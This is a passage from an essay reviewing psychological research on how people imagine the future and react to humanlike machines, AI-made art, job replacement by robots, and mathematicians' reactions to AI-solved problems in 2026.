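Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak instructions, and they reported a new experiment that did find an effect of distance in time. The original data partly address some of these complaints. When Calderon and colleagues excluded the people who had failed a comprehension check, about a fifth of those in the time experiment, the estimate stayed at 0.08. The effect didn't vary noticeably with language, and it was no larger in laboratories where the instructions had made participants feel a greater distance. Distance in time may still have some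 effect, but an effect this small could hardly turn optimism about the future into strong opposition.

Next year is much closer than the world of the ems, and people might think about the year 2150 in ways that experiments about locking doors would not reveal. Hanson's observation could also be correct even if construal level theory is false. A vague description of any future, near or far, leaves readers to fill in the rest, so how they fill it in matters.

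### Expecting a future full of people like oneself

When people imagine the future, they seem to fill it with others who agree with them. This fits the "belief in a favorable future", the expectation that others will come to share one's views. Rogers and colleagues found this belief in six studies of political views, scientific beliefs, and preferences in entertainment and products. It went beyond the common tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views today, and it was strongest when people thought of their view as a matter of fact rather than taste.

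This could explain the reaction Hanson describes without construal level theory. Someone who hears only that the future will be rich and advanced may assume that people then will share their values, and so like the idea. Then Hanson tells them about ems who don't mind deleting a copy of themselves at the end of a shift, and they can no longer assume that. Rogers and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their participants were predicting the opinions of human beings.

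People also expect to change little themselves. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In their first experiment, 7,519 people filled in a short personality test. Half then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the changes 30-year-olds predicted for their thirties with the changes 40-year-olds remembered from theirs. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted.

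The pattern was similar for values such as success and security, and for favorite foods, hobbies and best friends. Quoidbach and colleagues called this pattern the "end of history illusion", because people seem to think they have now become who they will always be.

To check whether people were instead exaggerating how much they had changed in the past, the researchers used a separate survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 is an exact match, the agreement was 0.52 between the two tests, 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

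Jarrett (2013) doubted this finding in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. The comparison is rough because the separate survey used a different personality test. A person may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. If you might become either shyer or more outgoing, your best guess at your future score is your present one, even though you don't expect to stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and they found the same gap. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed people over time to compare their predictions with what happened, as Jarrett had wanted. They also found that people on average underestimated how much they would change.

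The illusion is probably real when people predict their own next ten years. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* notes that people tend to expect their well-being to change, but not their personality. They picture the same self in better circumstances, which is close to Hanson's vague optimism. If people imagine the distant future in the same way, they will see its inhabitants as strangers rather than as what they or their children might gradually become. But Jarrett points out that nobody had shown whether the illusion extends to predictions about other people or human culture.

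### Seeing change as decline

People also seem to misjudge change in the past. *The Illusion of Moral Decline*, by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023), combined old and new surveys covering about 12.5 million respondents. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and they had been telling pollsters so for at least 70 years. But people's reports of their contemporaries' morality, such as whether others had treated them with respect, hardly changed over the decades. If morality had been declining, those reports should have gotten worse too.

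Mastroianni and Gilbert suggested that two biases produce the illusion of moral decline. People hear more about bad behavior than good, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the illusion weakened when people judged friends and family, whom they know from experience rather than the news, and the years before they were born, which they can't remember.

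People may judge their contemporaries by current standards, which would leave a gap in the argument. If standards slipped along with behavior, the ratings would stay level during a real decline, and the survey answers alone can't rule that out. This possibility matters for the dispute over value loss because anyone who warns that later generations will get used to a worse world is warning about slipping standards.

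The finding is weaker evidence about imagined futures than it might seem, because the proposed mechanism depends on memory and people have no memories of the future. It does give a reason to distrust the feeling that people are getting worse, and someone with that feeling may well expect the trend to continue.

### Which imagined changes sway people now

Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, studied which features of an imagined society affect what people support today. In eight studies with 595 participants in total, people pictured a changed society in 2050. Depending on the study, that society had curbed climate change, relaxed abortion laws, legalized marijuana or seen a religious group gain power. Participants rated how it would differ from today's society in its problems (such as crime and inequality), its development (such as education and technology), and its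 people's values and character. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' current attitudes toward the change.

Only benevolence, meaning how warm and moral they expected people to be, was consistently linked with those attitudes independently of their other expectations. People who thought legalizing marijuana would make others kinder tended to support it, whatever they expected it to do to technology or the economy.

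The studies were small, averaging about 74 people each. The causation could also run the other way, since people may imagine a kinder society because they already support legalization. There is some experimental evidence that imagination affects action, at least on climate. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action*, a review, describes experiments in which imagining a sustainable society made people more willing to act, especially if they liked what they imagined.

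Bain and colleagues asked only about human societies, so it is a guess that the pattern extends to machines. If it does, people might accept warm successors more readily than merely capable ones. That would help explain why the em world's fast growth and clever institutions appealed so little to Alexander, who worried that ems would end up unable to fall in love.

Research on imagined futures has mostly asked participants to think about human beings, whether tomorrow or next year, in their own lives ten years on, or in 2050. When Hanson asked his Twitter followers about descendants with alien values, most seemed much more worried about AIs than about humans, because they assumed that humans would still share more of their values. He says they couldn't explain much about why. Their answers suggest that the belief in a favorable future may not extend beyond humans, though an informal poll of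 one economist's followers can't establish this.

### Future Shock Levels

In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published "Future Shock Levels", a scale that ranks people by the most extreme technology they can contemplate calmly. The scale includes new kinds of mind.

| Level | What the person can take calmly | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people |
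| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Uploading, human-level AI, nanotechnology | Transhumanists, who want technology to transform human beings |
| 4 | Superintelligence, completely redesigned minds, the end of life as we know it | A very small group who look forward to superintelligence |

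Yudkowsky's rule for his scale of future shock is that people are enthusiastic about an idea one level above their own and react strongly to an idea two levels above. An idea three levels above frightens them, and one four levels above, he joked, could get you burned at the stake. *The Age of Em* is at level 3, three levels above the average person, so it should frighten them. By Yudkowsky's rule, the bare idea of uploading should be enough to cause that fear, whereas Hanson thinks people stay comfortable until they hear the details.

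The scale rests on the doubtful assumption that anyone who is calm about the technologies at one level is also calm about those at every lower level. Someone might be calm about journeys to other galaxies, which Yudkowsky put at level 3, but appalled by the genetic engineering of children, at level 2. Space travel need not change what people are or whether anyone needs them.

The scale also assumes that a person's level doesn't depend on how the technology is described. Yet *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a Foresight Institute notice recommending the scale, says that careful wording can move people up it. It also says that readers have found their level when lower ones seem boring and higher ones "flaky". But someone who finds an idea flaky disbelieves it and may not be shocked by it. In *Re*, an email to other enthusiasts, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using the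 levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them.

Nobody appears to have tested Yudkowsky's scale. A simple test would be to ask a few hundred people how disturbing they find a dozen technologies, then check whether those who are calm about uploading are also calm about nearly everything ranked below it. Repeating the survey with different descriptions of the same technologies would show how much the wording matters. Researchers would also need to ask separately whether people want each technology, because someone can contemplate a technology calmly and still oppose it. Yudkowsky was eager for superintelligence in 1999 but later became one of the best-known opponents of building it, without finding the idea any harder to contemplate.

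## Why machines with human abilities threaten people's sense of being distinct

Someone may be calm about voyages to other galaxies but bothered to learn that a machine composed the song they were humming. They liked the song and lose nothing because of it, and they may not even be a musician. But they had thought that only people could write such songs.

Psychologists call this reaction distinctiveness threat, the symbolic threat people feel when an outsider shows a trait thought to set their own group apart. The idea comes from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979 to explain rivalry between human groups. People get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to differ from others in ways they can be proud of. For most of history, humans compared themselves with animals and took pride in abilities that animals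 seemed to lack, such as language, logic and planning. Computers threaten this sense of distinctiveness because they are good at these things.

Once a machine shows such a trait, the line between people and machines looks less clear, and the theory predicts that people will try to restore it. The person humming the song might turn hostile and want machine-made music banned. They might deny that the machine has the trait, perhaps by deciding the song is hollow after all. Or they might accept that machines write good songs and decide that love or humor makes people special, rather than music.

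People don't need to think a machine is humanlike overall to react in these ways. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities. They placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for abilities such as planning and acting, and they thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. So if people feel threatened by a machine, they may be reacting to just one human ability it has.

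### Hostility toward machines that look human or act alone

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested the idea in 2016 by showing people pictures of mechanical robots, robots with a roughly human shape, and androids built as close copies of a person. The androids made people worry most about damage to humans and their identity, and the mechanical robots worried them least. People also thought the androids did most to blur the line between humans and machines, which seemed to account for the worry. Later research replicated the pattern and linked it to the robots' appearance rather than to how much of a mind people thought they had.

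The questions researchers use to measure this threat show whether people think the boundary between humans and machines is fading, but not whether they mind. For example, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, which adapts Ferrari's questions, asks people whether they agree that the development of robots "blurs the boundaries between humans and machines". An engineer who builds androids might agree and welcome the change.

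Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) studied what robots do rather than how they look. They found that describing a robot as autonomous made it seem more of a threat to human uniqueness and identity, and also to safety and resources, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). The description also worsened attitudes toward robots in general and increased support for halting robotics research. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Gray, Yam and colleagues) describes a similar finding that Yogeeswaran reported in 2016, that humanlike robots that could outperform people seemed to threaten both livelihoods and human identity. Because symbolic threats (to identity) and realistic threats (to safety and resources) rose together, it is hard to tell which turned people against robotics research.

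Pauketat and her coauthors separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), two traits that stories about AI usually combine. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, stopped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterward. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally, they rated how harmful AI in general might be and whether they would support bans on advanced AI.

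| Experiment | People | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Sentience and support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Increased | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Increased | Increased |
| 3 | 741 | Increased | No clear effect | Decreased |
| 4 | 1,451 | Increased | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where people learned whether Corion could feel but not whether it was autonomous. Those who read about the sentient Corion also assumed it was much more autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues think this assumption may have made the sentient Corion seem dangerous. The later experiments, where the effect disappeared, described both traits. They also took place after ChatGPT came out, which the researchers say may have changed how people reacted.

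The effect of autonomy was consistent but tiny. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in how harmful people thought AI was. It never clearly changed their support for bans. The questions about harm also mixed realistic and symbolic threats. A machine that changes its own goals is harder to control, so people could sensibly expect more harm from it without feeling less special.

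### Denying that the machine has the trait

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) examines how people would treat a robot that seemed human in every way. Speciesism usually means giving animals less moral weight because of their species. The paper extends the word to robots and argues that people deny them human qualities because they want to favor their own kind.

In their first experiment, with 204 participants, some people saw a photograph of a person, and others saw the same photograph but believed it showed an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's expected comfort averaged 7.01 with the "human" and 5.67 with the "robot". For real robots of the time, the average was 4.30. A randomly chosen person from the "human" group would expect to be more comfortable than one from the "robot" group about 65 percent of the time.

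In the next experiment, 301 people rated how much a pharmacy employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul. The employee was either the woman in the photograph or a real robot. The woman averaged 8.60 when presented as a human and 1.68 when presented as a robot. In a third experiment, the researchers told people that the robot would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could do everything a human employee could. People still gave it only 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The less they thought of it as a living organism, the lower they rated it on these qualities and the less they liked the idea of shopping where it worked. But the woman presented as human averaged only 7.62 for being a living, biological being, which suggests that some participants were suspicious or not paying attention.

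De Freitas and colleagues conclude too quickly that people judge robots irrationally. A robot that passes for human in a long conversation might still feel nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether it would. Someone who doubts that a perfect imitation is conscious may simply have a view about consciousness. People may also prefer a human pharmacist because they like dealing with other people or want people to have the jobs, not because they are prejudiced.

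In their last experiment, which is harder to explain away, 519 people watched a video of a supposed robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. Some also read that such robots work in radioactive mines, where the damage kills them. Others read that the robots wear out naturally and eventually die. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the miners' ability to understand harm at 40, compared with 49 for the robots that wore out. Moral concern was 35 for the miners and 49 for the others. Radiation shouldn't make a mind less able to understand what is happening to it, but people may find it easier to send a robot down a mine if they think it won't understand. Similarly, people in an earlier experiment thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the researchers labeled them as food.

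Even here, participants might have reasoned that nobody would build robot miners that understood their fate, and the drop in perceived understanding was modest, at 0.3 standard deviations. This is still the best evidence in the paper that people deny a machine's mind when it suits them. But the motive here was convenience, and the miners threatened human distinctiveness no more than the other robots did.

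### Judging art by its maker

Millet and colleagues, in *Defending humankind* (2023), ran four experiments with 1,708 participants and found that people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. The bias was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative, as one would expect if they were defending creativity as uniquely human.

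But given their beliefs, those people might also have good reason to rate the work lower. If you believe that machines can't create, you will conclude that a machine-made picture isn't creative, whether or not creative machines would upset you. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* offers another explanation, that people value art partly as a trace of its maker. Brushstrokes seem to carry something of the painter, and viewers take visible effort as a sign of quality. On this account, AI art loses less value when people see the AI as a tool, like a camera, because they can still credit the person using it.

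If people mark AI art down because it threatens them, an AI label should lower their ratings of an impressive AI painting more than those of a clumsy one, which poses no threat. If they mark it down because they miss the trace of a human maker, the label should lower both ratings by about the same amount. Experiments that only swap the labels on the same work can't distinguish between these two explanations.

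Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes research in which people judged writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it. The researchers found this bias very hard to change. People may keep the bias even when they like a machine's performance. In a preliminary study that Gray and colleagues describe, most visitors to a Japanese temple liked its robot priest, Mindar, but they donated less than visitors who had heard a human priest. These experiments measured audiences' reactions, not artists' own sense of loss.

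### Changing the definition of human

The remaining response is to give up the trait as a mark of being distinct and value other traits more. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin named this the "AI effect" in 2023, though computer scientists had already used the phrase for people's habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. Santoro and Monin first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those people thought distinctive, such as humor, beliefs and having a personality.

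In the main experiment, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 participants read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin write in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this group did not rate logic or language any lower. Their four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in all.

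*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports a larger drop in how essential people think agency is to being human. Its first experiment involved 240 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (thinking, planning and communicating), another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third read nothing. They then rated how essential seven such abilities were to being human. The average rating was 4.65 out of 7 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones, and 5.01 among those who read nothing. In a second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots again gave lower ratings, and they were more inclined to say that the line between humans and machines was blurring. Their ratings of emotions and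 desires didn't change.

People in one set of experiments still saw logic and language as part of being human, while people in the other seemed to see planning and thought as less essential to being human. The wording may explain the difference. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait was to being human. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* asked which abilities were "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (robots) to 7 (humans). Someone who has just read that robots plan brilliantly might move toward the robot end because planning now seems essential to robots, even if they think it is just as important to people as before. The AI effect is therefore better supported as a rise in how much people value feelings and relationships than as a drop in how much they value reason.

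That rise needn't be defensive. An article about AI, unlike one about trees, invites readers to compare people with machines. The comparison draws attention to differences such as personality and friendship, just as comparing a person with a fish draws attention to legs.

### Whether machines unite people

If AI makes people think about what humans have in common, it might make the differences between humans look smaller. Gray and colleagues describe research by Jackson and coauthors (2020) in which people who were more anxious about a growing robot workforce were less anxious about human groups other than their own. Reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice, and in a simulated economy, the presence of robots reduced racial discrimination in pay. Jackson's team called this sense of common humanity "panhumanism".

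By contrast, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported in 2020 that exposure to automation made people more negative about immigrants. In one study described in Esade's *The invisible shift*, people who imagined a robot replacing them at work were more likely to decide that immigrants should be the first to lose their jobs.

These results might be compatible. Someone who imagines losing their own job may see other workers as rivals for the jobs that remain, while someone who thinks about robots in the workforce generally may find it easier to see humanity as a single group. This is a guess, and to test it, the same researchers would need to present both situations to similar people. Even if Jackson's finding holds up, it would only partly encourage anyone who hopes that people will widen their idea of "we" to include machines, since people would be extending it to other humans because machines were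 outside it.

### When machines reach the remaining traits

Santoro and Monin ran their studies before ChatGPT made language models famous. Chatbots now tell jokes and maintain a recognizable personality, and both humor and personality were on the list of distinctive traits. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people would keep finding new ways to set themselves apart or get used to having so much in common with machines.

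Feeling would seem to be the hardest human trait for people to accept in machines. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* explains that people expect machines to compute and plan, so seeing agency in a machine rarely conflicts with their idea of what a machine is, but that many see the ability to feel as part of what defines a human. The theory therefore suggests that people should be most hostile to machines that feel.

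De Freitas and his coauthors found nearly the opposite. They showed 200 people (average age 26) a video of a professor explaining either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Participants then wrote about why the professor was probably right, which tends to strengthen persuasion, and looked at a picture of a humanlike robot called Erica.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | After "robots can't have minds" | After "robots can have minds" |
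|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a store with such robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interest in one as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Blurs the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threatens human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |

People who had heard the case for robot minds thought robots blurred the line between humans and machines more, but they were also more comfortable with robots. De Freitas and his coauthors infer that people's liking for robots with minds outweighs the threat to human distinctiveness. But the question about blurring doesn't show that anyone felt threatened. Someone who has just written a paragraph arguing that robots can be conscious will naturally say that they blur the line. Participants may also have been friendly to the robot to sound consistent, and being fond of a robot shop assistant is very different from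 accepting an AI successor.

Still, this result fits the larger experiments of Pauketat and her coauthors, in which sentience made people more inclined to treat AI fairly and with respect, and didn't make AI seem more harmful. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people playing simple money games were more generous to bots that seemed able to feel, and more trusting of bots that seemed able to think and act. So people may respond to a machine that seems to feel with sympathy at least as readily as with hostility.

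People also already expect AI to gain some of these traits. In a survey reported in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), Americans on average rated the minds of AIs that existed in 2021 at 36 out of 100 and those of future AIs at 55. When asked whether AIs' feelings are worth the same as human ones, they averaged 1.9 out of 7 for current AIs and 3.2 for future ones.

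Sympathy for machines could lead people to treat each other worse. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people see a humanlike mind in AI with social and emotional abilities, but a lesser one than a person's, and that their view of actual people then falls toward their view of the machine. In LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who watched robots do things such as dancing were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, people saw other people as more human. The danger here comes from blurring the line between people and machines, whereas distinctiveness theory predicts that people will defend that line.

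People may also retreat to traits that no machine can be shown to have. In a survey by De Freitas and his coauthors, 98 people rated consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning as more intangible than tangible. A machine can't prove that it has a soul the way it can prove that it plays chess, by winning, so someone who makes the soul the mark of humanity will never have to give it up. The same is true of having grown from living cells, which many of the people the researchers interviewed eventually gave as the key difference.

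### Substratism

Substratism means giving a mind less moral weight because of the material it runs on. A substratist would care less about an artificial mind than a human one even if both felt the same pain. Pauketat and Anthis analyzed answers from 283 people. They measured substratism with six statements, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and compared it with many other possible influences on moral concern for AIs.

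Substratism was among the strongest predictors of moral concern for AIs. People one standard deviation above average in substratism scored about half a standard deviation higher on excluding AIs from considerations of fairness, after adjustment for factors such as age, politics and general outlook. Science fiction fans, people who felt positive emotions toward AIs and people who believed that technology can have a spirit tended to show greater moral concern.

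However, substratism and moral concern are linked partly because the statements used to measure them mean much the same thing. A person who agrees that artificial beings always count for less will probably also deny that fairness applies to them. The statement that artificial beings always count for less also doesn't mention what they are made of. Someone might agree with it because they think no machine will ever feel anything, and change their mind if one did. To isolate substratism, a researcher would have to describe two minds with identical feelings, one biological and one not, make sure that participants accepted the description, and ask how much each mind mattered. The pharmacy experiments suggest that getting participants to accept the description would be the hardest step.

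Pauketat and Anthis also found that feeling a threat to jobs and safety, or to human identity, barely predicted whether people excluded AIs from moral concern. This is weak evidence against the idea that people withhold moral concern mainly to protect their sense of being special. It is weak because answers to the three questions about identity were only loosely related, so the scale may not have measured a single feeling.

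De Freitas and his coauthors used a similar scale in an experiment with 610 people. About 65 percent scored high enough on anti-robot speciesism to prefer a store with a human employee to one with a perfectly humanlike robot, by an average of 1.27 points out of 10. The other 35 percent showed no clear preference. But a third experimental group first rated the employee as a human and then learned that she was a robot, and its members lowered their ratings of her regardless of how they had scored on the scale. The researchers suggest that even people with little prejudice against robots may resent a deception.

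The research on anti-robot speciesism compares humans with machines, but future successors may be hard to place in either group. De Freitas and his coauthors wonder whether people would find robots more acceptable if they contained biological material, and whether the divide will weaken as humans become more technological. Bernal's brains in cylinders would be a good test of whether people object to what a successor is made of. As long as the brains remain living tissue, a consistent substratist should accept them and give less weight to an upload with the same memories and affections. A person who recoils from both must have some other objection.

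## How people react to losing their work or craft to machines

Some people would object to a successor of any material because of what it would leave humans to do. Suppose a translator's employer replaces her with software but keeps paying her full salary for life. She gains free time and, like Caplan's General Motors shareholders, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars, receives an income without doing the work. But most of those shareholders never learned to build a car, while she spent 20 years learning to do something difficult. Her salary can't replace work that showed everyone, including her, that she could do it, or colleagues who noticed a well-turned sentence, or having somebody waiting for the next chapter.

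This kind of loss is hard to study because people who lose their work usually lose their income too. Researchers can separate the effects by comparing two ways of losing the same job, since the lost wages are the same, or by studying people who were never paid for their work.

### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni compared losing a job to a robot with losing it to another person, based on 11 studies with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic scenario, in which a firm that needs to cut costs can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some participants judged this as outsiders, while others imagined being among the employees to be replaced.

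Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67 percent of people considering someone else's job preferred a human replacement, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own. The other 60 percent preferred to lose it to a robot. Big Think's *Study* gives similar figures, 62 and 37 percent, for 300 people who reportedly answered both questions.

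When people imagined others losing their jobs, they felt sadder and angrier if the replacements were robots rather than humans. When they imagined losing their own job, human replacements upset them more. Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed. In a survey of 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon, the workers also preferred being replaced by robots.

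Granulo and his coauthors attribute the reversal to how people judge their own worth. A warehouse worker replaced by another person will probably wonder what that person has that she lacks, but she is much less likely to compare herself with a mechanical arm. Participants did rate replacement by a robot as less threatening to their identity than replacement by a person. Participants also felt less threatened by human replacements who relied on AI, perhaps because they gave the technology some of the credit.

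The same people, however, saw robots as a greater threat than human workers to their future employment. Rotterdam School of Management explains that people realize a robot's advantage over them may be permanent. Someone who loses out to a better worker can hope to improve, but they may never again earn a living from a skill that a machine has made obsolete. Many participants chose the option they thought worse for their job prospects because it was easier on their self-respect. Lost income seems unlikely to explain that choice, though the choice was hypothetical.

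The outsiders' preference may have a simpler explanation than comparisons of self-worth. They may care about workers in general, and when one worker replaces another, somebody still has a job.

This difference in viewpoint also matters for reading opinion polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March and found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But only 30 percent of employed respondents worried that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. So at least four in ten workers expected fewer jobs without worrying much about their own. They were judging job losses as outsiders, the position from which Granulo's participants most disliked robot replacements.

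How much comfort people take in losing work to a robot may also depend on the job. Few warehouse workers compare their strength with a forklift's, but people take pride in being clever or creative, and they may find it harder not to compare themselves with a machine that is better at those things.

### Making things with a machine's help

A person can also keep a craft and let AI do part of it. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies of how this feels, with 651 participants who used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one creative work they had made alone and another made with AI, then answered the same questions about both. Writing and visual art were the most common choices. Most of the works were unpaid (in the second study, 209 of the 250 made alone and 198 of the 250 made with AI), so lost earnings can't explain the results.

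These are the average ratings from that second study, whose participants were British:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| The work reflects who I am | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| It contains love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| It took effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| It is of good quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Felt guilty | 1.41 | 1.84 |

Authenticity here means feeling like oneself rather than wearing a "false face". Four in five people felt more authentic when they made the work on their own, according to a rough estimate from the spread of the answers. People also felt fewer positive emotions and more guilt, shame and disgust when they used AI, but the negative emotions rose from such low levels that few people can have been seriously distressed.

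People's tendency to value what they have worked hard on seems to explain only some of these differences. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for effort, the differences in quality and in motivation to create for its own sake disappeared, but the differences in authenticity and love remained. They think love is the main reason for the authenticity gap. The difference in love accounted for about 55 percent of that gap in their statistical model, and about 41 percent when the model also included effort, quality, uniqueness and monetary value. Effort was the next largest factor, at about 13 percent.

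This is less conclusive than it sounds, because people rated love and authenticity together, and someone who feels that a poem isn't really theirs will probably mark it down on both. The third study tried to change how much love people saw in the work they had made alone. Half of its 200 American participants read about the passion that goes into creating things, and the other half read that creating can feel routine. Their average ratings for love were 5.97 and 5.64, too close to rule out chance, and authenticity hardly differed either. It is still unclear whether love produces the feeling of authenticity.

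A more basic difficulty is that participants had decided for themselves when to use AI. Someone might write their sister's wedding speech alone and let AI draft the flyer for a yard sale, but the speech would have felt more personal either way. In the second study, 59 of the works made alone were crafts, hobbies or DIY, compared with only 25 of those made with AI. Random assignment would have solved this, but Carson and colleagues decided against it because they doubted that people would care enough about a task set in an experiment. Their reason is sensible, but some of the effect attributed to AI may come from people using it for projects they never cared much about.

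Carson and colleagues also cite 2026 research by He, which found that using AI reduced the sense of ownership and control more in experts than in novices. If that is right, people who have put the most into a craft stand to lose the most, even if they keep practicing it.

### The mathematicians

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers that its AI had written, with solutions to hundreds of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Mathematicians with permanent posts still get paid when somebody else proves a theorem, but they could lose much of what they worked for.

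One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many optimization problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumors of an AI proof spread. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, had been working toward a proof since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), recalls their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

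Aaronson guessed that Moshkovitz was feeling every emotion at once, and he saw two consolations for her. She had always believed the conjecture, which many of her colleagues doubted, and she had been right. Everyone else who cared about solving clearly stated problems was also now in the same position. The second consolation fits what Granulo and his coauthors found, since no human rival had beaten her. Moshkovitz called the new construction "some alien craziness", but she could imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

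Other mathematicians grieved. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, cried so hard that he woke his daughter, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public was gone. Alain Valette said he stood among ruins, without the questions that had guided 46 years of his career. Matt Zaremsky, whose group had spent four years closing in on the Boone–Higman conjecture, compared them to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur. He said a company had now dynamited the site, handed over the bones and driven off.

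Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, gave the response that best separates the craft from its results. She grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favorite problem. Someone who wanted only the answer would have been pleased to get it early. Chu also had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and Tristan Humbert had to redraft his research plan while applying for jobs. Younger mathematicians faced a threat to their careers at the same time as the threat to their sense of who they were.

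In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton says that unsolved problems, a resource mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, had given the profession structure, long-term goals and a yardstick for progress. If someone solved a famous problem, colleagues in distant fields could tell that she was good. Nicholas Williams was sad to see the end of an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years refining the craft.

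Much of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. Wilton objected that the company had not named any authors, submitted the papers to journals or disclosed how often its attempts failed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed an open letter against how AI companies were treating mathematics. A more considerate company could have met many of these complaints, but Chu would still have lost her years of quiet thinking.

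These reactions may not be typical, because the hosts of Proofs and Prompts asked for people's "gut feeling" within two days of the announcement, and mathematicians who felt little had less reason to write in. Earlier, in July, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own research, at least in the near future. Their views may have changed once AI had solved their problems, or they may have differed all along from the mathematicians who wrote in.

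### When a score stops showing skill

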